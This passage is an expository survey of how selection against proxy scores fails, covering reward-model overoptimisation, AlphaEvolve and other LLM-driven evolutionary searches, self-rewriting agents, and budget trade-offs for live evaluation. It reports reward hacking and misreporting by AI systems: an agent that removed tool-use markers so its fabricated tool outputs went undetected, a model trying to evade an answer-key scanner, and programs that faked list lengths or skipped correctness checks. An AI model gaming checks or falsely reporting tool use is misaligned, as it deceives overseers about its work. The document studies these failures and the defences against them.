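Engineers using evolutionary search don't have this difficulty, because they choose the goal before the search begins. When Sims's tall creatures scored well by falling over, it was clear what he had wanted. So the argument over peacocks has little bearing on whether a search for walking robots can fail in the way John and colleagues describe.

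### Evidence from learned rewards

The clearest measurements of this effect come from language models. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers independently, and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This tests a single round of selection without inheritance.

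Gao and colleagues measured what happens as n increases. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, selected answers with them, and checked the selected answers with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell as selection became stronger. Gao and colleagues fitted it with this formula:

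gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from those the language model would normally give, and α and β are constants for each reward model. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

Choosing from more independent answers increases d very slowly, from about 1.6 for 33 answers to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. With larger reward models, performance peaked higher and declined less, and more training data also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

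Normally distributed error with constant variance cannot explain the fall in true fitness, because true fitness never declines in that model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may continue to give higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which each change to the language model builds on the last, somewhat as in evolution. The gold score again rose and then fell, but it peaked higher than with best-of-n. In this experiment, the proxy was still useful when changes built on each other, because they produced better answers as well as overoptimised ones.

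Kwa and colleagues later looked for signs of heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored thousands of texts, both random strings and the output of a language model, and also searched directly for text with an extreme score. The scores for the language model's output were roughly normally distributed, and the direct search found nothing extreme enough to matter. Heavy-tailed errors therefore probably did not cause the fall that Gao and colleagues observed, although the two studies used different reward models. Kwa and colleagues also warn that their theorems about selection assume independent errors, and real errors probably aren't independent.

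In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion in the original. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and measured the highest gold score that each could reach by selecting from up to 8,192 answers.

The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57% for a formula proportional to M. Growth with log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Returns diminish quickly under either form. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

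Their theory, which assumes normally distributed true rewards, also implies a limit on the gain from any fixed set of comparisons. Once the number of answers is roughly proportional to the number of relevant comparisons, choosing from more answers cannot raise that limit, and further gains require a better reward model. Both experiments, however, used a larger model as the standard of truth, so they measured how far a reward model departs from the larger one. People's real preferences could differ from both.

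## What changes when language models write the candidates?

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes its answers independently and gets no feedback on which one was selected. Some evolutionary systems put the selected candidates back into the model's prompt, and the model rewrites them into new candidates. The model then performs mutation and recombination, while an ordinary program usually still computes the score.

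### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. Its users supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. AlphaEvolve picks some of the higher-scoring programs found so far.
2. It gives them to a language model, along with the problem description and any advice from the user, and the model writes altered versions.
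3. The evaluator runs each new program and computes its score.
4. The programs with the highest scores become material for later rewrites.

Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for a solution, rather than programs that print one directly. Suppose the problem is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each program searches for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and gets the score of the best arrangement it finds. Calling the language model is slow, but a single call can produce a program that tries millions of arrangements.

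AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of rewrites to get good results. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, partly because it uses more capable models and gives them more information about earlier attempts.

### Finding flaws that random changes would miss

GenProg could only delete, swap or copy statements, so it found exploits by accident. A language model has learned from a great deal of code and can make a large, coherent change in one step.

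Using a language model to write candidates matters most for exploits that need several changes at once. Selection can assemble an exploit step by step only if each step raises the score. Suppose an exploit needs three changes that are useless without one another, and random mutation makes each one independently in 1 of every 100 candidates. About one candidate in a million will contain the exploit, so a search that tries 2,000 candidates has a 0.2% chance of finding it. If a language model makes all three changes in 1 of every 500 rewrites, the same search has a 98% chance.

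The same knowledge can also prevent exploits. A language model reads the problem description, so when asked to sort a list, it is unlikely to write a program that returns an empty list by mistake. Whether informed variation makes exploits more common overall therefore depends on the model and the evaluator.

The number of candidates also becomes a poor measure of how hard a search has tested its evaluator. One AlphaEvolve program may try millions of arrangements before it returns the best. Other systems use coding agents, which can run the evaluator and revise their work several times before they submit a candidate. A search with only a few hundred candidates can therefore have many chances to exploit any flaw in the score.

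In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a system that used language models and evolution to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company reported large speed-ups over standard code, but outside readers who tested the kernels found that some of the speed-ups were false. The system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the check that their output was correct. Sakana acknowledged the problem and tightened the evaluator. A score based on speed is reliable only if the correctness check is too, because a kernel can be fast by skipping the work.

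### What AlphaEvolve's users saw

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 mathematicians at US and European universities used AlphaEvolve over three months. They chose their own research problems and created more than 2,300 experiments. Some rarely wrote code, so an assistant helped them turn a problem into a starting program and an evaluator.

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, interviewed the participants after three or four weeks of use. They also analysed messages from a shared discussion channel and the records of every experiment. Two of the researchers independently labelled recurring themes in the interviews and messages, then compared their labels.

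Exploits were a frequent problem, but the researchers did not count them, so the study doesn't show what share of the experiments they affected. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

Another participant described a program that created its own type of list and redefined how its length is computed, which Python allows. If an evaluator scores a set of points by the length that the list reports, a program could return three points in a list that reports a length of 600. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but that protection fails if the evaluator relies on an operation that the candidate has defined. In this example, the evaluator could copy the points into an ordinary list and count them itself.

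To catch such problems early, the researchers added a critique agent, a language model that reviews the experiment before the search begins. Its prompt describes loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team has seen. Participants found the agent useful, and the researchers say it was effective at identifying common exploits, but new ones often emerged during the search. The study did not compare experiments with and without the agent, and the researchers acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how well their tools work.

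Participants usually dealt with exploits by running a short experiment, looking at what it produced, changing the evaluator and starting again. Since a program could be more than 1,000 lines long, they mostly checked the mathematical objects it had built, or pictures of them.

Fixing a score can also create a new gap between the score and the goal. One mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The original score gave no credit for a near miss, so the search had little to guide it. The mathematician suggested rewarding solutions that cut most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the team then proposed a large penalty for missed edges, so that the search could try incomplete solutions but still favour complete ones.

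### Checking every candidate with a second agent

A critique agent that works only before the search can't inspect the programs the search will produce. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that checks candidates throughout the search. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the score. Programs that fail this check can't become parents.

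The researchers tested Vesper on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square whose sides are 1 unit long. They used two OpenAI models to write programs, gpt-5.2-codex and the less expensive gpt-5.1-codex-mini, and the less expensive one did all the checking. Each search could use 40 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. There were two runs for each setting:

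| Model writing programs | Second agent | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Highest score | Highest valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452 | Not checked | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | Not checked | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

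Without the second agent, the stronger model produced an impossible score of over 10 billion. The circles' total area can't exceed the square's, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 from the unchecked runs before comparing the results.

After that correction, the second agent did not change the stronger model's best score. When the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts, the best valid score was slightly lower with checking (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). The checks used part of the token budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that checking helped the stronger model, but the valid scores don't support this. The second agent did keep false results out of the population, but in this task a simple limit on the score would have caught the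 most extreme ones with almost no computation.

A second agent should be more useful when nobody knows the highest possible score, or when an exploit raises the score only slightly. The experiment didn't measure how often the agent missed an exploit or rejected a legitimate program, so the agent's value in those cases is uncertain.

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, though the evidence comes from only two models on one task. The checker flagged none of the weaker model's programs, compared with 7.8% of the stronger model's, or 16.6% with the database. The weaker model was checking its own work and may have missed its own tricks, but it produced no impossible scores in the unchecked runs either, which supports the researchers' conclusion.

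### Keeping the answers out of reach

Some searches give a model access to the correct answers so that it can learn from past failures. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine language models could improve a harness, the program that gives a language model instructions, tools and memory. Each model repeatedly edited the harness and tested it on 160 validation tasks. The researchers then ran each model's final version on 448 held-out tasks.

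Most of the models made large improvements. The original harness scored 29.7 out of 100 on the held-out tasks, and the best evolved one scored 46.3. A combination of harnesses written by people scored 47.5.

The model editing the harness could read the validation answers, so it might have copied them into the harness. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues ran the harness in a separate environment that contained the questions but not the answers. They kept the scoring code on a computer the model could not change. The held-out tasks gave further protection, because memorised validation answers would not help with them.

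The harness could also look for the answers online. Many tasks required web access, so the researchers couldn't turn it off. Instead, they scanned the retrieved text for signs that it came from a benchmark's answer key, and scored any attempt that had received such material as zero. An unsuccessful search for the answers did not count as a violation.

A scanner that looks for known patterns can miss text that a model has paraphrased or encoded. Huang and colleagues therefore had an AI agent review the full record of every run. The agent found that one model, MiniMax M3, had tried to evade the scanner. The researchers set the affected scores to zero and recalculated the model's result. They did not measure how many violations the review missed.

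These controls do not prevent ordinary overfitting. For three of the models, Huang and colleagues report the final harness's score on both sets of tasks:

| Model | Validation score | Held-out score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 | 38.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.4 | 39.4 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.6 | 39.1 | 3.5 |

Kimi had the highest validation score of the three but the lowest held-out score. At the end, it went back to its best-scoring version, while the other two kept their last version. One would expect a larger drop from validation to held-out score after choosing the highest of 20 noisy scores.

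Part of the difference may also come from the validation tasks being easier than the held-out tasks. Qwen's validation scores started at 33.0, while the original harness scored 29.7 on the held-out tasks. Scores for identical versions of Qwen's harness also varied by 2.2 points. The three held-out scores are too close to show which model did best.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In Evo-Bench, the model that edits the harness works inside a separate harness that never changes. A coding agent can also edit its own harness, which may make the agent better at producing the next version.

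*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a search that works this way. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on programming problems instead.

The search starts with one agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own attempts at the test problems, proposes an improvement and adds it to a copy of its code, leaving the underlying language model unchanged. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

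After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it was given, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so the gain was nearly a third smaller than it had appeared. A score based on 50 problems has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a search that selects high scores will tend to pick an agent that was lucky.

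Most of the improvement carried over to other problems and language models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although the search had never used those problems. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, reaching 24.5%. After a switch to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench problems, and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. These results are all benchmark scores, however, and METR found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

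Zhang and colleagues also found a clear exploit when they gave the search a different goal. Their agents sometimes wrote that they had run a tool when they had not, and even made up its output, so the researchers wanted to evolve an agent that no longer did this.

The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. The language model tended to copy these markers from earlier parts of the record when it made up a tool's output, so a checking program detected false reports of tool use by looking for markers in the model's own text. An agent that produced no false reports and used tools throughout received the maximum score of 2.

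One agent scored 1.67 by making real improvements. Another got a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes because it had removed the code that added the markers, although it had been told not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checker could not detect its false reports. Zhang and colleagues found that such exploits were more common when agents could see the checking program. This agent could not see the program, but it still controlled the evidence that the program used.

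### When a good agent has poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming problems will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) tests this assumption and finds that an agent's own benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how good its descendants become. An agent that seems weaker may have better descendants than a strong one, as The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* explains.

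Suppose agent A solves 50% of the test problems and its three offspring solve 45%, 42% and 39%. Agent B solves 40%, but its offspring solve 48%, 52% and 56%. A search that ranks agents only by their own scores will choose A over B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates clade metaproductivity, a measure based on the scores of an agent's descendants. In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. A's offspring average 42% and B's average 52%, so B is the better choice.

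The search has to estimate this measure from the descendants it has tested so far, and a new agent has none. Thompson sampling accounts for this uncertainty. It draws a random value for each agent from the range that the evidence makes plausible, and the search picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few or no tested descendants has a wide range, so the search still chooses it sometimes.

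The Huxley-Gödel Machine produced better agents than earlier self-improving systems on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, and used less computing time. But its measure still depends on benchmark scores, so it can't correct a flaw in the benchmark. It could also favour an inherited exploit. If an agent had removed the markers for tool use, its offspring would inherit the change, and their perfect scores would make the agent look like an excellent ancestor.

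Researchers disagree about whether the evaluator should change as well. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise its search method, its memory and its procedure for making revisions, but not the official evaluator. On ten algorithm-design tasks, the agent's average held-out performance was 20.5% better than that of EvoX, which can change fewer parts of its search. A fixed evaluator prevents an agent from lowering the standard, but the agent can exploit any flaw in the evaluator throughout the search.

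A fixed test also stops being useful once agents have learned everything it can measure. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a system that makes the evaluation harder as the agent improves. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab, 2026) outlines how a frozen evaluator scores each new agent, so the agent cannot change the standard during its own test. But a search that evolves evaluators also needs a measure of how good they are, and that measure can have its own proxy gap.

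### When the evaluator checks the goal itself

The proxy gap can almost disappear when the evaluator measures exactly what people want, as it can for many mathematical problems. For example, if 26 circles fit into a square without overlapping, the arrangement cannot fail under any conditions of use.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in several areas of mathematics. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

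AlphaEvolve also found exploits, mostly where the evaluator only approximated the mathematical problem. In a post reproduced in Neon Vagabond's *Math discovery at scale*, the mathematician Terence Tao, who worked on the project, describes AlphaEvolve as extremely good at finding them. Some solutions were degenerate cases that met the stated conditions trivially, and others exploited rules that were too lenient about small errors.

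Suppose the evaluator allows two circles to overlap by 0.0001. Each radius can then grow by 0.00005, which adds 0.0013 to the sum of the radii for 26 circles. Vesper's best score was only about 0.0002 higher than AlphaEvolve's. A small tolerance can therefore add more to the score than the improvement a search is trying to find. One solution is to shrink the circles at the end until none overlap, then record the lower score.

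Georgiev and colleagues also mention evaluators that check a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at every one of these points and negative everywhere else, so it passes. If the evaluator checked every 0.01, −sin²(100πx) would pass.

A better test uses a limit on the function's slope. If the function is never steeper than L and the evaluator checks points a distance h apart, the function can't fall more than Lh/2 below its value at the nearest checked point. So if every checked value is at least Lh/2, the function can't be negative anywhere in the interval.

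An approximate score can still be useful during the search if an exact check follows. One problem Georgiev and colleagues worked on was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. An exact score could count the touching pairs, but it would not reward bringing two cylinders closer together. They got better results, and got them faster, with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

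Checking individual examples is not enough when the goal is a rule that works in infinitely many cases. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for Kakeya sets with as few points as possible. Their sets lie in a grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number, and a line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the opposite side.

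The evaluator tested each program on many large primes, but a program could do well on all of those and fail on the next. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is at most:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 13, the set contains 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the set's size and proved that the construction works. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

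A proof that passes Lean's check is correct for the statement written in Lean. If that statement contains a mistake, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. People therefore still need to check that the statement's definitions and conditions describe the problem they meant to solve.

AlphaEvolve found another construction in four dimensions, but its proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that any mathematical discovery made by AI needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who can certify it.

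Engineers can use similar methods for some parts of a design. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary parts of an arithmetic circuit, a change that had to pass strict verification. AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. No proof could establish how much the rule would save, because the savings depend on which jobs arrive. After more than a year in use, the rule was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

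## When should a search pay for live evaluation?

Teams can rarely prove that a candidate meets a practical goal, so most eventually have to run some candidates live. Each live evaluation uses money or time that could have gone toward many proxy scores. It's usually best to use the proxy to find promising candidates and live tests to choose among them.

### Splitting a budget

Suppose a team has a budget of 1,000 units. A proxy score uses 1 unit, and a live evaluation that measures true fitness exactly uses 50. True fitness and proxy score follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.6. The results below are in standard deviations above the average candidate.

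If the team spends its whole budget on the proxy, it can score 1,000 candidates. The highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24, so the winner's expected true fitness is 0.6 × 3.24, or about 1.9. The same budget covers live evaluation of only 20 candidates, but the best of those also has an expected true fitness of about 1.9.

The team does much better if it spends half on each:

1. It scores 500 candidates by proxy, for 500 units, and keeps the top ten. Their scores average about 2.4, so their true fitness averages 0.6 × 2.4, or 1.44.
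2. The finalists' true fitness varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.83. Most of this is variation that the proxy can't predict.
3. It tests all ten live, for another 500 units, and picks the best. The best of ten is typically 1.54 standard deviations above their average, which adds 1.54 × 0.83, or 1.27.

The winner's expected true fitness is therefore about 2.7. Any split from 300 proxy scores and 14 live tests to 700 proxy scores and six live tests gives a value within 0.1 of that.

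The advantage of mixing depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | 1,000 proxy scores | 20 live tests | 500 proxy scores, 10 live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

With a very accurate proxy, live tests add almost nothing. With a poor one, most of the benefit comes from the live tests.

The value of live testing also depends on how much of the budget each test uses. With a correlation of 0.6 and live tests at 10 units each, the team could test 50 finalists instead of ten, and the result would rise to 2.9. At 250 units each, it could test only two, and the result would fall to 2.2, which is still better than using the proxy alone. At 500 units, the team could run only one live test after scoring 500 candidates, which could show that the leader is bad but couldn't find a better candidate.

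Exploits make this calculation unreliable because their errors are far larger than the normal model allows. If one candidate in 1,000 has average true fitness but gets a huge proxy score through an exploit, the proxy-only plan's result drops from 1.9 to 0.7. The mixed plan is affected little at first, because a live test exposes the exploit and the team loses only one of its ten places.

But selection spreads exploits through the population, and once 2% of the 500 candidates have one, those candidates fill all ten places. If their true fitness varies as much as everyone else's, the best of the ten will average about 1.5, which is worse than the best of 20 candidates chosen at random. If they are near-copies of one ancestor, the best will average close to 0. The team would not foresee this from a correlation measured before the exploit appeared.

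### Checking during the search

Live tests at the end may therefore come too late. Jin and colleagues proposed evolution control, which uses real evaluations during the search. In individual-based control, the program tests some candidates in every generation with the real fitness function. In generation-based control, it tests every candidate in some generations and relies on the surrogate in the others. Both supply new data for retraining the surrogate.

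In experiments described in a patent application, Jin and Sendhoff trained a neural network on 600 points from an earlier search of the Ackley function with two variables. The network had a false optimum, and a new search that relied on the network went to that false optimum. Adding 150 randomly chosen points removed it. With 12 variables, however, adding 450 random points to 1,000 others did not help, because the points were spread too thinly.

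They then tried individual-based control on the 12-variable problem. When the program chose candidates for real evaluation at random, it had to test at least nine of the 12 candidates in each generation. Testing about half was enough only when the program chose the candidates with the best predictions and retrained the network along the way. On a second function, Rosenbrock, choosing the best predictions required six tests without retraining and five with it.

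Testing half of the candidates is a modest saving, and the right share changes as the surrogate gets better or worse. Jin warns that a fixed schedule can make the search oscillate strongly when the surrogate's errors are large. Jin and Sendhoff's method adjusts the schedule after each cycle of generations:

next number of real generations = minimum + ⌊(current error / largest allowed error) × (maximum − minimum)⌋

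Suppose a cycle has six generations, of which between one and five use real evaluation. If the surrogate's error on the latest real results is 60% of the largest allowed, the next cycle uses real evaluation in 1 + ⌊0.6 × 4⌋ = 3 generations, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the error falls to 20%, only one generation uses it. The minimum should never be zero, because the program can't detect that the surrogate has become inaccurate without real results.

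Jin and Sendhoff tested this on the shape of a turbine blade, which had to lose little pressure and turn the airflow to a set angle. One search used surrogates for 185 generations and called the airflow simulator 874 times. Another used only the simulator for 73 generations, which took about the same number of calls. The final pressure losses were 0.110 and 0.113, and the angles were almost identical. But the search with surrogates had settled after about 120 generations, and they estimate that it saved over 30% of the computing time. They report only one run of each, so this estimate is a rough guide.

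A search can also test the candidates with the most uncertain predictions, or one from each cluster of similar candidates, both of which Jin and Rasheed list as options. The transferability approach for robots also uses its few real trials to learn where the simulator is wrong.

Hanawa and colleagues also used their artificial surrogate to compare three ways of using real evaluations. If the surrogate picks the better of two candidates less than 57% of the time, they recommend testing half of the new candidates in each generation. Above 57%, they recommend running 30 generations on the surrogate alone between real tests. The third method, prescreening, discards children that the surrogate rates below their parents and tests the rest. They found it best only with a perfect surrogate.

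Those thresholds probably place too much trust in a real surrogate, because its mistakes aren't random. Prescreening is slower but safer, since a child replaces its parent only if it scores better in a real evaluation. Even when the surrogate guessed at random, prescreening did about as well as a search with no surrogate.

### Evaluation in stages

A search can also run a series of tests, each using more resources than the last, and pass only the better candidates on to the next. Suppose simulating a full walk takes 60 seconds of computing, and 80% of gaits fall within the first five. Simulating 1,000 full walks would take nearly 17 hours, but stopping the simulations of those gaits when they fall would cut this to about four and a half. The remaining gaits could then be tested in a more detailed simulator, and the best of those on the robot.

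The early stages need to identify failures accurately, but they don't need to identify the best candidate. If they reject a good candidate, it never reaches the later stages, however accurate those are. For example, an early test would reject a gait that stumbles at the start and then walks well.

Drug development also works in stages, from laboratory screens to animal studies and human trials. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models it with normally distributed scores. In the model, when good drugs were rare, raising a test's correlation with the final outcome by 0.1 often increased the share of real successes more than screening ten times as many candidates. Similarly, in the budget example, raising the proxy's correlation from 0.6 to 0.7 lifts the result of 1,000 proxy scores from 1.9 to 2.3, about as much as scoring 10,000 candidates with the original proxy.

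Several less accurate tests in sequence are a poor substitute for one accurate test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good enough to succeed and each test is set to pass a tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 screens 14 candidates for every real success it finds. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 must screen 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 must screen 70, because each stage wrongly rejects some good candidates.

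A second test can make the selection worse if its scores correlate closely with the first test's but only weakly with the final outcome. Two walking simulators built on the same faulty model of friction would give high scores to the same bad gaits, and their agreement would look reassuring. A crude test of whether the motors overheat would probably add more information, because it would catch a different kind of failure.

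### Tests that evolve against the candidates

Fixed tests become less useful as candidates improve, because nearly every candidate passes the easy ones. One solution is to evolve the tests too, as Hillis (1990) did for sorting networks in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*.

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort any list of 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. Mathematicians reduced the record from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

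Hillis first evolved sorting networks against random samples of test lists. The population of 65,536 networks was spread over a grid where neighbours mated, and runs lasted up to 5,000 generations. Every network began with the 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs share. The best evolved network needed 65 comparisons. The population tended to settle on a few imperfect designs, and after the first few generations most of the tests were so easy that they didn't separate good networks from bad ones.

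He then added a second population of parasites, each a set of 10 to 20 test lists. A network's fitness depended on how well it sorted the lists at its grid location, while the parasite there scored a point for every list the network got wrong. When many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it spread, and those networks lost their advantage. Each network also needed fewer tests, because the surviving tests were those that caught mistakes.

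The best network now needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gives only the best network from each method, so it's hard to judge how large the typical improvement was.

These contests have several known problems, including cycling. Suppose controllers for a walking robot evolve against terrains. While most of the terrains are gravel, the controllers adapt to gravel, which favours icy terrains. The controllers then adapt to ice and lose what helped them on gravel, so gravel becomes the harder test again. Both populations keep changing, but no controller learns to handle both surfaces. Keeping an archive of old tests makes cycling less likely.

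The tests can also become so hard that every candidate fails. All the scores are then equal, so selection can't favour better candidates. Rewarding tests that some candidates pass and others fail helps to prevent this. A third danger is that the tests drift towards cases that never arise in practice, such as a slope of loose marbles, and candidates get worse at ordinary ones.

Scores from such a contest are hard to interpret, because passing 90% of the tests may be much harder in generation 1,000 than in generation 100, or no harder. Measuring progress requires a fixed standard. Sorting networks make this easy, because a network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list. A program can test a finished 16-position network on all 65,536 such lists, but no similarly complete check exists for a robot on every terrain.

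### Evolving web pages on live visitors

A busy website can test many candidates at once on real users. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes Ascend, a commercial system that evolves web pages this way. A candidate's fitness is its conversion rate, the share of visitors who do what the site's owner wants, such as registering or buying something.

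The site in the case study connected people with online education programmes. Its designers listed nine elements of a search form, such as colours and button text, with two to nine options for each, giving 381,024 possible designs. The first 37 candidates each differed from the existing page in one element, so that few visitors would see a terrible page. Later candidates combined elements from successful designs, with occasional random changes.

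Ascend tests each new design on a set number of visitors, such as 2,000, then drops the weaker half of the population. Designs that survive get more visitors in the next generation, so the evidence about them improves. The search ran for 60 days, or four generations, and tested 111 designs in 599,008 visits. The best evolved page had a conversion rate of 8.22%, a 46.6% improvement over the original page's 5.61%.

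Miikkulainen and colleagues then ran a separate A/B test, which shows different versions of a page to different visitors at the same time. Over about 6,500 visits, they measured an improvement of 43.5%. We can't infer much from the small drop from 46.6% about how much luck had inflated the first figure, because the standard error would be about 13 percentage points even if the visits were split evenly between just the old page and the new one. But the test is good evidence that the new page had a higher conversion rate.

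Without such a check, luck can look like a large improvement. Suppose 37 designs all have a true conversion rate of 5% and each gets 2,000 visitors. The standard error is about half a percentage point, so the best-scoring design will appear to convert at about 6%. The team would report a 20% improvement even though all the designs are equally good.

*Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) reports that Ascend routinely improved on human designs by 10–200%, and *Ascend by Evolv* mentions improvements of up to fourfold. Most changes to shopping sites do far less. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) cites an analysis of 6,700 A/B tests in which the average effect was about zero and 90% of effects were within roughly 1.3% of zero. Testing a design on 2,000 visitors can't detect an effect that small. Ascend changes many elements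 together, which may explain part of the difference, but the larger figures come from people describing a product, so they call for some caution.

*Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2018) acknowledges that the winner of such a search is most likely a design that got lucky, and suggests two changes. The first is to send more visitors to designs that are doing well, so that the program wastes fewer on bad ones. The second is to save the 20 best designs from all generations and test them again at the end. This final round has 19 phases. In each, the program splits traffic equally among the remaining designs, then removes the one with the lowest conversion rate.

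They tested this on simulated visitors, with 500 runs for each method. An ordinary search got 11,000 visits per generation, while the new method got 10,000 and saved another 10,000 for the final round. After ten generations the new method had used less traffic in total, yet its chosen designs had significantly better true conversion rates. Unlike real visitors, the simulated ones never changed their habits. Miikkulainen and colleagues note that good designs gradually lose their advantage as seasons and trends change, and suggest repeating the search every few months.

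Even a perfectly measured conversion rate is only a proxy for what the site's owner wants. The best pages in the education study replaced the button text "Request Info" with more active phrases like "Get Started". More people clicked, but a click on "Get Started" may not mean the same thing as a request for information, and the study did not measure how many visitors went on to enrol. Purchases are closer to a shop's goal, but customers may return the goods or never come back. A live test removes the difference between simulated and real visitors, but the search can still reward the wrong behaviour.

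### Watching the gap during a run

A team can notice a widening gap between proxy scores and real performance early by regularly checking the current leaders with live trials or held-out tests that selection does not use. Suppose the best gait's simulated distance rises from 9 metres to 11 and then 16, while its distance on the robot goes from 8 to 9 and stays there. The gap grows from 1 metre to 2 and then 7. The second measurement is no reason to stop, because the robot is still improving. By the third, the simulated distance is still rising but the robot is no longer walking any farther.

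The team should also check whether the proxy still ranks the leaders correctly. The rank correlation between proxy and live scores will normally be lower among the leaders than in the whole population, so the team should compare it with the correlation among leaders from earlier generations. With only ten leaders the correlation is very noisy, so a single low value means little, and several in a row are a better warning.

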